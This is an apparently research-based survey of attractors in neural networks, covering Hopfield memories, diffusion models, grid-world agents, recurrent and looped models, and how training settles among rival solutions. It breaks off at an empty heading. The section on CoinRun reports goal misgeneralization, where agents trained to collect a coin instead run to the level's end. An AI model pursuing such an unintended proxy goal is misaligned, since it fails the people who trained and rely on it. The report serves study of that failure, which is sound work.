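| Group of units | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | + | + | + | + | − | − | − | − |
| B | + | + | − | − | + | + | − | − |
| C | + | − | + | − | + | − | + | − |
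| D | + | − | − | + | − | + | + | − |
| W | + | + | + | − | + | − | − | − |
| X | + | + | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| Y | + | − | + | + | − | − | + | − |
| Z | + | − | − | − | + | + | + | − |

W is the majority of A, B and C, and X, Y and Z are the majorities when one of the three is reversed. Suppose one engineer stores A, B, C and D and another stores W, X, Y and Z. The rule gives both networks the same links. Links within a group are positive, and links between groups 1 and 8, 2 and 7, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5 are negative. All other links are zero. Each linked pair of groups has two stable arrangements, so both networks have 2⁴ = 16 attractors, the eight patterns in the table and their reversals. All 16 have the same energy and equally large basins.

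The first engineer would call W spurious, and the second would call A spurious. Yet no one could tell the two machines apart by testing their behaviour or inspecting their links. Any explanation of one machine's behaviour also explains the other's, so a goal that differs between them cannot be part of that explanation.

A network's training history, or the purpose behind it, can still determine which outcomes count as errors for its users. The first engineer has good reason to complain when the network ends in W. But this standard is for judging the outcome and doesn't help predict it. The objection therefore defeats only the claim that training history gives the network a goal that explains which state it ends in.

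An attractor can also be intended without having been stored. Hopfield found that raising every unit's threshold made the state with all units off a likely end state, although nobody had stored it as a pattern. The network reached this state from starts that didn't resemble any of the memories closely enough, so a user could read it as "not familiar". An engineer who raises the thresholds for that reason intends the attractor.

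### Removing spurious attractors

In 1983 Hopfield, Feinstein and Palmer proposed a remedy for unintended attractors called unlearning. The network starts in a random state and settles. Each link then changes slightly to raise the energy of the end state, weakening it to protect the memory. The self-learning network reverses the sign of this change, strengthening its end states to find better solutions. Watson and colleagues regard attractors created during learning as predictions of good states that the network has not yet visited, whereas a designer of associative memories would regard them as faults.

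Unlearning weakens whichever end state the network reaches, whether it is a spurious state or a stored memory. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, reports that unlearning requires a lot of computation and does not fully remove spurious states.

Hopfield's storage rule limits the network to 0.138N patterns, but Elizabeth Gardner showed in 1988 that the best choice of links could store up to 2N random patterns. She related each pattern's stability to a margin, the amount by which each unit's incoming signal supports its correct sign, and larger margins give larger basins.

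Dense associative memories change the energy function instead. They raise each overlap to a power n before adding the results, and n = 2 gives the original network. Suppose the current state has overlaps of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 with three patterns. In the signal to each unit, each pattern is weighted by its overlap raised to the power n − 1. With n = 2, the second and third patterns together outweigh the first, by 0.5 to 0.4, and the network moves toward a mixture. With n = 4, the weights are 0.064, 0.027 and 0.008, so the first pattern outweighs the other two combined and the network recalls it.

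Mixtures also become shallower as n increases. A three-pattern mixture is 3/4 as deep as a memory when n = 2, but only 3/16 as deep when n = 4. According to Pham, capacity grows in proportion to Nⁿ⁻¹, or exponentially with N if an exponential function replaces the power.

Dense memories have their own spurious attractor, however. *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Associative Memory* finds that when the units update with random noise, there is an attractor at zero overlap for every n above 2. It disappears as the noise falls to zero. Dense networks that reach the right memory typically do so faster and with fewer errors, but the noise must be lower for dense networks to avoid the zero-overlap state.

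### Images that become attractors through training

In Hopfield's network, a designer sets the links by a formula meant to create attractors, but ordinary training can also create them unintentionally. Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019), in *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, trained autoencoders, which are networks that learn to reproduce their input. Their main example had ten layers and learned to reproduce 500 small ImageNet photographs almost perfectly.

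They then repeatedly fed the output back in as the next input. Perfect reproduction makes each photograph a fixed point, but not necessarily an attractor, since a slightly altered copy could move away from it. To test for attraction, they calculated each photograph's Jacobian, the matrix that describes how small changes to the photograph alter the output. If all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, as they were for all 500 photographs, small changes eventually die out.

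The team looked for spurious attractors from 60,000 other starting points, 40,000 unfamiliar photographs and 20,000 samples of random noise. Every run ended at one of the 500 training photographs. If a spurious attractor had drawn even 0.005% of such starts, the team would probably have found it. Some of their other autoencoders did have spurious attractors, so this result does not hold in general. Damaged photographs sometimes led to the wrong training photograph, usually a similar one, so an attractor that training created can still be the wrong answer for a particular input.

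These autoencoders make it harder to identify a system's goal from its training history. Training rewarded copying each photograph but did not specify what should happen to other images over repeated passes. In another of the team's autoencoders, which stored 2,000 handwritten digits, a single pass could leave an unfamiliar digit almost unchanged, but repeated passes turned it into one of the training examples. A user who wanted to copy any image could fairly call all the training examples spurious attractors. The training history identifies the 500 photographs, but it does not determine whether being drawn to them is a success or a failure. The same doubt applies to a trained agent that settles into a state its training neither rewarded nor ruled out.

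### Spurious attractors as the start of generalization

An associative memory fails when it produces something nobody stored, but an image generator is meant to produce new images. Diffusion models, a common kind of generator, learn to remove noise from training images, then make new images by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. Pham, Raya and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization to Generalization*, treat this generation process as an attempt to recall a training image.

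The argument starts from an ideal model that has learned its training set exactly. Such a model has the same form of energy as one kind of dense associative memory, with the amount of noise in place of temperature. Suppose the training set consists of two numbers, −1 and +1. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the energy has a minimum near each number. Once the standard deviation reaches 1, the two minima merge into the simplest spurious state, a single minimum at 0, which is neither of the stored numbers.

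Real models don't learn their training sets exactly, so Pham and colleagues tested the prediction on four collections of images, training 38 models on each with training sets of increasing size. They generated four times as many images as each model had trained on, and sorted them by looking for near-duplicates:

| Kind of image | Near-duplicate in the training set | Near-duplicate among the generated images |
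|---|---|---|
| Memorized | Yes | Yes |
| Spurious | No | Yes |
| Generalized | No | No |

When a model generates the same image repeatedly, that suggests an attractor, because a model that can generate a continuous range of images almost never produces one twice. One spurious image was a shirt with a single sleeve. The model generated it several times, although the training set had only shirts with two sleeves or none.

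The models mostly reproduced training images when trained on little data and mostly produced new ones when trained on a lot. Spurious images were most common at the boundary between the two, which was at about 4,900 training images for photographs of churches. Wider models needed larger training sets to reach the boundary, as one would expect if they can memorize more.

Spurious images generally had smaller basins than memorized ones, but much larger than generalized ones. In the models trained on small photographs from CIFAR-10, spurious images also had the lowest energy of the three kinds during the transition. As with the spin-glass states, the energy reading would therefore rank these unintended states above the memories.

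The evidence for spurious states in these models is good, since the same peak appeared in all four collections. The sorting of images is less exact; with twice as many generated images, the method found more spurious ones near the peak, presumably because it takes more attempts for a weak attractor to produce a duplicate. Some images initially classed as generalized may therefore have come from attractors. Pham also acknowledges that spurious states mark the onset of generalization but have not been shown to cause it.

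The researchers had to consult the training set to separate spurious images from memorized ones. They also measured how sharply the energy curves around each image, which requires only the model, but this did not separate the three kinds consistently across training set sizes. This fits the example of the two engineers, though less strictly, because a better internal test might exist for diffusion models, while no internal test could tell two identical networks apart.

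*Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) describes generalization in these models as a failure to store all the data points. This idea has a precedent in Hopfield's original paper, where two patterns that differed in only ten of a network's 100 units often fused into a single attractor. If both patterns are noisy examples of the same thing, the fused attractor may represent it better than either example does. *Inferring Concepts from Noisy Examples in Hopfield-like Neural Networks* (2026) defines success as this kind of generalization, which a network achieves if its attractors are closer to the underlying archetype than to the examples it received. By that standard, a storage rule that keeps every example separate hinders generalization, even though it would be ideal for a memory.

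Pham's thesis extends the comparison to text. It examines diffusion models with about 24 million, 135 million and 384 million parameters, which generate text by repeatedly revising random words. Pham replaced some words in a sentence and measured how many the model restored. As the training set grew, the models restored training sentences less reliably and unseen test sentences more reliably, until the two rates converged. These models have no explicit energy function, but Pham argues that basins of attraction are enough to make something an associative memory.

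Pham describes basins around training sentences and basins around unseen sentences as the same kind of object. If "spurious" meant only "not in the training data", every attractor at an unseen sentence would be spurious, including those that make the model useful. The designer wanted a model of the language, and the training sentences were samples of it, so the model succeeds when it restores an unseen sentence and would fail if it could restore only the training sentences.

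## Attractors in the behaviour of trained networks

A memory network's end state is a pattern of unit values, while a trained agent's is a way of behaving, such as standing at a destination or walking back and forth between two places. People can also tell an agent what to reach, and that target is then another candidate for its goal.

### From a policy to a map

A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. If it always picks the same action in the same state, and the world responds predictably, each state has exactly one successor. The agent and its world then form a system with a fixed rule, like the rules that square a digit or add 3 to it. If the number of states is finite, every path ends in a single state or a loop. In a small world, a computer can follow every path and list all the attractors and basins exactly.

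Dash (2026), in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, did this for agents on an 8 by 8 grid. In each training episode, the agent had to reach a given goal square within 16 moves. It could move up, down, left or right, and a move into the outer wall left it where it was. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise. A small neural network estimated the value of each square from the coordinates of that square and the goal. A square's value is the reward the agent can expect from there, reduced by 1% for each move of delay. The agent moved at random at first and relied increasingly on these estimates over 500 episodes. After training, Dash switched off the random moves, so the agent always moved to the square with the highest estimate.

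Dash repeated the training with 20 seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices. With 64 possible goals for each seed, this gave 1,280 maps. On average, the agents reached the goal from 44% of starting squares. The best agent reached it from 67% and the worst from 26%, although the settings were identical. This gap did not show up during training, when the worst agent succeeded in 41% of episodes and the best in 39%.

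The failed runs ended at a wrong square or in a loop. The agent had no action for standing still, so it could get stuck on one square only by pushing against the wall. Under this rule, a loop can contain only two squares unless estimates are tied. When the agent leaves the square with the highest estimate in the loop, that square is still next to it, so the agent steps back.

Small errors are enough to create such traps. Perfect estimates would be 1 next to the goal, 0.99 two squares away and 0.98 three squares away, so an error of 1 or 2% can create a false peak. The basin sizes also imply that nearly every start that would ever have led to the goal did so within 16 moves. The failed runs therefore ended at other attractors, and more time would not have helped.

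### Measuring a map

Dash describes each map with four measures:

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Local goal support | Share of the squares next to the goal from which the agent moves into it |
| Goal basin | Share of all squares from which the agent eventually reaches the goal |
| Competing basin | Share of all squares in the largest basin of any other attractor |
| Fragmentation | 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of all the basins |

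If a map has three basins that contain 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 of the squares, its fragmentation is 1 − (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.62. This is the probability that two randomly chosen starts lead to different attractors, and it is the same whichever basin belongs to the goal. Fragmentation is close to zero both when every start leads to the goal and when nearly every start leads to one trap, so it is informative only alongside the other three measures.

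Local goal support needs the least calculation because it depends only on the squares next to the goal, of which there are at most four. The agent moves one square at a time, so it can enter the goal only from one of these squares. If local goal support is zero, the agent never makes that move, so it cannot reach the goal from any starting square outside it.

Low but nonzero support also predicts failure. Dash counted a goal as a failure if the agent reached it from fewer than a quarter of the starts, and predicted failure whenever support was 0.5 or less. This rule had a precision of 0.921 and a recall of 0.929. It flagged 672 of the 1,280 maps, of which about 619 were failures, and missed about 47 other failures. Since roughly half of all the maps were failures, flagging every map would have given a precision of only 0.52.

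High support for a goal does not guarantee that the agent will reach it. For 34 goals that were away from the edge, the agent moved into the goal from all four neighbouring squares, but reached it from only 59% of starts on average. The other starts belonged to basins that contained none of those four squares.

Dash does not explain why the agents so often walked past a goal they were next to. One possible reason is the training procedure, which adjusts the estimate for a square when the agent moves out of it. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, so the agent never moves out of the goal square. The estimate for that square would then be extrapolated from other cases and could easily be lower than the estimate for a square nearby.

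In half of the maps, the basin of a single competing attractor contained at least half of the squares and more than the goal's basin did. The goal's basin covered at least three quarters of the grid in only 34% of maps. Results for the same trained network also differed sharply from one goal to another. One network reached the goal from every start when the goal was (3,4), but when it was the diagonally adjacent square (4,3), most starts led to a loop in another part of the grid.

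### What is the goal of an agent that ends up elsewhere?

Suppose an agent is instructed to reach square g. It gets there from 12 starting squares, but from the other 51 it ends up stepping back and forth between a pair of squares, T.

On the single-goal reading, the goal is g and the 51 runs are failures. This reading requires something that singles out one attractor. Here the instruction does so, and it is an input to the network, not just the designer's intention. But the reading predicts the agent's behaviour badly. An agent whose goal is g should head for g after someone pushes it a square or two away from T, but this one will usually return to T. The reading is better at predicting the effect of more training, which rewards only arrival at g and so should tend to shrink T's basin.

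On the conditional-goals reading, the goal is g for runs that start on 12 of the squares and T for runs that start on the other 51. This reading correctly predicts all 63 runs and every recovery from a push that stays within a basin, but it also makes all 63 runs successes, including the 51 that earn nothing.

The disjunctive reading, that the goal is "g or T", predicts that each run will end in one or the other, but not which. It also implies that the agent should head for g if someone walls off T. But the agent chooses its moves by the estimates for the squares, and a wall would not change the estimates around T. The agent would therefore probably settle on the square with the highest estimate still open to it, right beside the wall, like the ball that rests against a barrier.

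This behaviour fits the energy reading, in which the agent's goal is to raise the estimated value. The estimate is never lower after two moves than it was before them, because the agent could always have used the second move to step back. The reading is also more plausible here than for a Hopfield network, because this network calculates the estimated value and the agent acts on it.

The estimate can also be wrong, which helps the single-goal reading. Training shaped it to predict the reward for reaching g, but it is high at T even though the agent will never earn that reward. On this reading, the agent has the goal of reaching g but is mistaken about how to get there. The single-goal reading can therefore explain failure by comparing the agent's internal estimate with the reward it actually earns.

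The account assumes that the number represents closeness to g and doesn't merely cause moves. One could test this by naming other squares as the goal. If the false peak at T then moved or disappeared, the estimate there would at least depend on g. If T still trapped the agent under nearly every instruction, it would be hard to argue that the agent was trying to reach g and had misjudged the distance.

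### Finding where a network's inner state settles

Dash's network calculates each estimate in one pass, so all the settling happens on the grid. A recurrent network also has an inner state s, which it repeatedly updates by a fixed rule F, and this state can have attractors of its own.

David Sussillo and Omri Barak introduced a widely used method for finding them in 2013. As *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) explains it, one sets the input to zero and measures how far the state moves in one update:

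q = (1/N) × |s − F(s, 0)|²

N is the number of units. A computer then adjusts s, but not the weights, to minimise q. It repeats this from many states that the network passes through in normal use; *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) used 10,000. The last step is to calculate whether small displacements from each resting state grow or shrink, because q is also zero at resting states that are not attractors, such as x = 0 in the equation dx/dt = h + x − x³ when h = 0.

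The method also finds slow points, where the state almost stops changing. If h is 0.5, the equation has only its upper attractor, but the speed still has a local minimum near −0.58, close to where the lower attractor disappeared. A network that runs for a limited time may use such a point much as it would an attractor.

The results of these searches depend on the task. Networks trained to judge whether reviews were positive had a line of near-resting states, along which the state could move as evidence accumulated. The line attracts nearby states, but no single point on it is an attractor, because a state pushed along the line does not return. In networks trained to sort requests into seven kinds, *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) found at most one attractor for each kind.

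An inner attractor need not be a state that the network uses. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) studied agents that had learned to navigate, and let their inner states settle under a constant, averaged input. As the states settled, they still indicated the agent's position for about 25 steps, then became steadily less accurate. The final resting states alone would not have shown what the inner state was for.

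Resting states also do not show where one basin ends and another begins. In *Finding separatrices of dynamical flows with Deep Koopman Eigenfunctions*, Dabholkar and Barak (2025) train a second network to produce a quantity that is zero on the basin boundary and grows at a constant percentage rate along every path away from it. For the equation with h at zero, this quantity is x/√|1 − x²|. At x = 0.1, it is 0.1005. One time unit later, x is about 0.264 and the quantity is 0.273, which is e times as large.

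The method was applied to a network of 64 units that had learned to remember which of two signals came last. It used the boundary between the two memories to find a small push that would switch the network from one to the other. This push was smaller than the push needed straight towards the other memory, so the distance to the other attractor overstates how much disturbance a state can absorb.

### One end state from every start

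An equilibrium model is a network that repeatedly updates its state z by a rule f(x, z), where x is the problem, and takes its answer from the state once it stops changing. *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation* (Anil, Pokle and colleagues, 2022) calls such a model path independent if it ends in the same way from every initial z. For example, repeatedly halving the sum of z and 1 is path independent because z always approaches 1, but repeatedly adding 1 to z is not.

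To measure path independence, they had the network solve two problems from the usual initial state, then solve each again starting from the other's end state. The alignment score is the average cosine similarity between the old and new end states for the same problem, which is 1 if the two states point in the same direction. They also searched for initial states that would lead the model astray. One task was to find the way through 13 by 13 mazes after training on 9 by 9 mazes. The other was to say, at each position in a 64-bit string, whether the number of ones so far was odd, after training on 32-bit strings.

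| Model | Alignment score | Accuracy | Accuracy from the worst starts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes, path dependent | 0.32 | 87% | 0% |
| Mazes, path independent | 1.00 | 100% | 100% |
| Bit strings, path dependent | 0.62 | 67% | 0% |
| Bit strings, path independent | 0.99 | 100% | 100% |

Across many models, higher alignment scores correlated with better performance on problems harder than those in training. Path-independent models improved when they ran for longer, while the others got worse once they ran for more steps than in training.

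To test whether path independence improves accuracy on harder problems, Anil and colleagues retrained 12 models in different ways. Starting half of the training examples from random states or varying the number of steps raised both the alignment score and accuracy on harder problems. Penalizing the model for reaching similar end states lowered both. This is good evidence for a causal link, although each change to the training could also have affected accuracy in other ways. Path independence does not require a resting state. One of their models settled into a cycle and still solved nearly every maze.

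The models can reach a different answer for each problem because they read the problem again at every step. Labovich (2026) proves in *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* that a network that sees the problem only at the start can generally only select from a fixed list of isolated resting states. In the equation, a problem given as the starting value of x selects a basin, which suits the conditional-goals reading. The only possible answers are then −1 and +1, or 0 from a start exactly on the boundary. A problem given as the constant push h changes the conditions, so the attractor itself moves, and a path-independent model has only one candidate for its goal under each set of conditions.

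A single attractor can still be a wrong answer, and examining it may not reveal how the network reached it. *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) describes 64 looped transformers, which apply the same layers repeatedly. All of them solved every problem of the lengths seen in training, but on longer problems their success rates ranged from 0 to 100%, and from 10 to 95% among networks of the same design trained with different seeds. Several measures taken after the networks had settled could not predict which ones would succeed. These measures did not include the alignment score, but the result is a reason not to treat settling well as proof that a network has learned a general method.

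### Rival solutions to a Sudoku

Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, studied a network with more than one attractor for the same problem. The hierarchical reasoning model, which solves puzzles by updating an inner state many times, solved 55% of a set of very hard Sudokus. On many of the others, its state settled at a wrong answer. When Ren and Liu started it near the right answer, it usually got there in one or two rounds, but near a wrong one it stayed for many rounds or forever. (A state that it eventually leaves without a push is, strictly speaking, a slow point.)

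In one example, the wrong answer was a shallow local minimum of the number of broken Sudoku rules. On the way to the right answer, the count rose slightly before falling to zero. This resembles the energy reading, in which the goal is to break fewer rules, but Ren and Liu think it is too early to conclude that the network minimizes this count.

When the puzzle had only one row or one square missing, the network often found the solution and then moved away from it. It was stable on only about 75% of these easy puzzles. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training data fixed this and raised accuracy on hard puzzles to 59.9%.

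Exchanging all the 1s and 2s in a Sudoku gives an equivalent puzzle, but this network processes it as a new one and may end in a different basin. Running nine relabelled versions of each puzzle and taking a vote gave a larger gain, raising accuracy from 55% to 73.2%. Combining this with the easier training puzzles and votes from several stages of training brought it to 96.9%.

Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, changed the training to enlarge the basins of correct solutions. They started each run from a random state and added a little noise at every step. The resulting model solved 86.4% of the hard Sudokus in 16 steps and 93% in 64. With 128 random starts of 64 steps each, it solved 99.8%. An ordinary network without repeated steps solved 2.6%.

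When a network is run from many starts, one way to select the final answer is to take the run that changed least in its last few steps. Before the new training, this could work worse than a majority vote, because a run can settle just as firmly on a wrong answer. After the training, it was more reliable than the vote. Low energy does not reliably mark the intended states of an associative memory, but here training had created an internal sign that usually marked the correct answer. Huang and colleagues therefore treat convergence as a learned signal whose reliability depends on the training, rather than as proof of correctness.

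### Inner attractors in language models

Several language models now also apply the same layers repeatedly before producing each word. The largest early example, Huginn, has 3.5 billion parameters. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that Huginn was trained on 800 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In a few worked examples, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) found that Huginn's inner state came to rest for many tokens, circled for others and drifted steadily for some. The same pattern appeared from different random starts, so the model seems to be path independent even where it does not come to rest.

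Not every looped language model settles into a resting state. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran four of these models on 256 mathematics questions. Huginn and two others approached resting states quickly, while the fourth, Ouro, kept drifting. Their experiments suggest that models without stable internal dynamics fail when they run for more loops than in training. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that performance typically peaks at a certain number of loops and then falls sharply.

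Sometimes a network's design produces an attractor before any training. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) describes an image classifier whose inner state follows a single moving attractor with a lag of about one step. An untrained copy also had an attracting state at every step, because the design ensured one. Training affected where the attractor lay.

None of this determines how an agent built on such a network will behave. Even if the network's inner state always settles, giving one action for each input, the agent's sequence of actions can still loop, as it did with Dash's agents, which had no inner dynamics.

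### From small worlds to large agents

One part of Dash's analysis, the argument about zero support, applies to agents of any size because it needs only a goal that can be entered from a known set of states. If an agent can submit a report only from a page with a "submit" button, and never presses that button, it will never submit the report, however well it does everything else.

The percentages are much less likely to carry over. An 8 by 8 grid has 4,032 pairs of start and goal, and the agents had only 500 training episodes. On a 12 by 12 grid, which has 20,592 pairs, Dash used the same number of episodes, and the share of maps in which the goal's basin covered at least three quarters of the squares fell from 34% to 10%. The drop may reflect too little training for the size of the grid more than any property of large worlds, and longer training might have removed many of the traps on both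 grids.

Listing every basin quickly becomes impossible as the number of variables grows. For robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously, *Morse Graphs* (2022) divides the state space into cells, runs the controller briefly from each cell and records which cells the robot reaches. This finds attractors and basins down to the size of the cells. But with 100 divisions per variable, two variables give 10,000 cells and ten give 10²⁰. *MORALS* (2023) therefore first compresses the robot's state into a few learned variables, which works only to the extent that the compression preserves the basins.

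A language-model agent has far more states, because its state includes the text it has read and written. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of just 100 tokens. Such agents also usually pick tokens partly at random, so a state has many possible successors and the agent may eventually escape from a trap. A state that includes the whole growing text never repeats, even when the agent is stuck in an obvious loop.

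Sampling is still possible, since its accuracy does not depend on the number of states, but it requires a rule for deciding when two runs have ended in the same place. On Dash's grid, one could compare the squares where the runs ended. For text, someone has to choose which differences to ignore, and the number and size of the basins will depend on that choice.

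## How training settles on one solution among several

Some of Dash's agents reached their goals far more often than others, although their training differed only in the random seed. Training is itself a dynamical system. Its state is the network's weights, its rule is the training procedure, and its end states are trained networks. The seed fixes the starting weights and usually the order of the training examples. If training can end in several kinds of network under the same settings, it is multistable, and the seed determines which kind it produces.

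Training and the agent it produces have different attractors. Training adjusts the agent's weights towards values that give low loss. Once trained, the agent acts with its weights fixed, and its attractors are the states of the world that its actions tend to lead to. Training can therefore settle on an agent that has very low loss but whose actions lead to an outcome nobody wanted.

### Equal loss, different rules

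Training data often fit more than one rule. Suppose a network has to recognize the finishing point in a video game, and in every training example a coin and a wall appear either together or not at all. Let a be 1 if there is a coin and b be 1 if there is a wall, and let both be 0 otherwise. A toy network with two weights, u and v, gives the output

u³a + v³b

and should output 1 when both are present. (The cubes imitate a network three layers deep, where a signal passes through three weights in a row.) The loss depends only on how far u³ + v³ is from 1. It is zero for a network that responds only to coins, for one that responds only to walls, and for every mixture that adds up to 1.

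When training takes very small steps, the weight u grows at a rate proportional to u² and the weight v at a rate proportional to v², so the larger weight grows faster and the gap between them widens.

| Starting u and v | Final u and v | Output for a coin alone | Output for a wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 and 0.05 | 1.00 and 0.09 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.10 and 0.09 | 0.97 and 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
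| 0.05 and 0.10 | 0.09 and 1.00 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

All three networks have zero training loss. The solutions form a curve, and a network pushed along it stays at its new position, so no single point on the curve is an attractor yet. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, adds a small penalty on u² + v². This sum is 1 at either end of the curve and 1.26 in the middle, so the network slides to the nearer end.

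Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) created a similar ambiguity in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* for 270 small transformers that learned to classify strings of brackets. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was properly nested, or had neither property. A network could succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind. The team then tested the networks on strings such as "))((", where the counts match but the nesting is wrong. One group of networks accepted nearly all of them and another rejected most of them. A small third group judged them by the first bracket alone. That rule fails on half of the negative training examples, and these networks did not use it on strings like those in training.

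Networks with one layer never learned nesting, while those with two or three layers learned either nesting or counting, depending on their settings and random seed. Weight decay made the outcomes more consistent, as in the toy network. It favoured counting in networks with one or three layers but nesting in those with two, so neither rule was simpler for every design.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports a similar split on an addition task. Under otherwise identical settings, some random seeds produced networks that could add longer numbers than they had trained on, while others produced networks that could not. An average over the seeds would describe hardly any of these networks.

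### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example of a network learning the wrong one of two rules. The researchers trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles on the way to a coin. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agents still handled the obstacles competently but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. This is called goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

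Agents trained with other seeds also ran to the right instead of seeking the coin, so the wrong goal appears to have been the usual end state of training rather than the result of an unlucky seed. The agents did not ignore the coin entirely, however, since they missed it less often than an agent that could not see it would have.

In a related experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, although colour and shape had identified the target equally well in training.

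Changing the training data can determine which solution an agent learns. Langosco and colleagues found that the agents went for the coin much more often if its position was random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent could find coins anywhere.

The incentive to learn the difference can still be very weak. The coin was worth 10 points, so an agent that missed every displaced coin would average 9.8 points if 2% were displaced and 9.999 if 0.01% were. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) recommends concentrating training on situations where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score, which gives rare cases like these more influence.

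*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) proposes that the amount of data matters because a network settles on the rule that gives the shortest total description of the rule and the data. Suppose "run right" takes 10 bits to specify and "go to the coin" takes 110, but describing the data takes an extra 0.1 bits per level under the simpler rule because that rule sometimes fails. With more than 1,000 levels, the more complex rule gives the shorter total description.

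### Separate regions of low loss

If different rules belong to different attractors of training, the loss should rise somewhere between the networks that follow them. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found such rises in loss between copies of BERT, an early language model. Each copy was fine-tuned, or trained further, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of a small final layer.

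The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences. But some relied on shared words, so they tended to accept that "the dog scared the cat" implies "the dog was scared by the cat". Others handled such sentences much better. Juneja and colleagues measured the loss along straight lines between the copies' weights. It stayed low between two copies of the same type but rose between copies of different types. Relabelling the units leaves every output unchanged, so it could not turn one type into the other.

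A region of low loss may not attract training runs, so the team also tracked copies as they learned to recognize paraphrased questions. Some word-matching copies near the edge of their group drifted towards the other group, but copies near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it. This is good evidence that the regions trap training runs. In the sentence task, however, the two groups also differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary sentences, so the barrier may partly separate better-trained copies from worse ones.

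Training from different seeds can lead to the same region. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) describes 18 models that learned specified behaviours, such as applying a cipher, from different seeds. On the straight line between two versions of a model, the worst point measured kept a median of 98% of the gain from training. This result is compatible with the BERT result because the training data here specified the behaviour, whereas the copies of BERT differed on sentences that their data had not settled how to handle.

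A barrier on the straight line between two regions also does not prove that they are disconnected. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared two optimizers, AdamW and Muon. An optimizer is a procedure for turning the slope of the loss into changes in the weights. In a small network built for the purpose, the two optimizers reached separate regions of zero loss, and every path between those regions passes through higher loss. In GPT-2 language models, the straight line between their solutions crossed a barrier, but a curved path avoided it. Such a path would let a training run move from one solution to the other only if the training procedure tended to follow it.

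### The volume hypothesis

According to the volume hypothesis, training finds some kinds of solution more often than others mainly because they occupy more of weight space. Differences in volume can be enormous. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) notes that if one minimum is twice as wide as another along every weight, its volume is 2ᴺ times as large in a network with N weights. With only 100 weights, that is a factor of about 10³⁰.

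One way to test the hypothesis is to find networks that fit the data without training them. In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang and colleagues (2023) drew weights at random until a network classified every training example correctly. This is practical only with very few training examples. In that range, the networks did about as well on new examples as networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of reducing the loss step by step.

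Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared how often training and random sampling produce each solution. They trained a network a million times from random weights to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones, and each time recorded its answers on the same 100 test images, for which there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers. They also estimated how often random weights would give each set, counting only weights that fit all 10,000 training images. Such weights are too rare to find by guessing, so they used an approximation for very wide networks.

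The two methods had 913 sets of answers in common. These accounted for 97.7% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the random sample, and the two methods' probabilities for a given set typically agreed to within a factor of ten. This is strong evidence for the hypothesis in small networks, although it depends on the approximation.

Later tests disagreed. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, recount that Peleg and Hein found random networks worse than trained ones with up to 32 training examples, while Yang and colleagues found support for the hypothesis with much more data. Pakman and colleagues covered the range in between with a method from statistical physics that estimates how many settings of a network have a given accuracy. To make this possible, they used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1. For their basic network and handwritten digits,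 the accuracies on new images were:

| Training images | Typical random network that fits them | Network trained by gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap generally shrank with more data in their other comparisons too, but it never closed. Volume therefore seems to explain more of the outcome as the data increase, while the training procedure still contributes. Network design also matters. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that the hypothesis fails for a simplified type of network when it is wide relative to its depth.

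### Measuring the volume around one network

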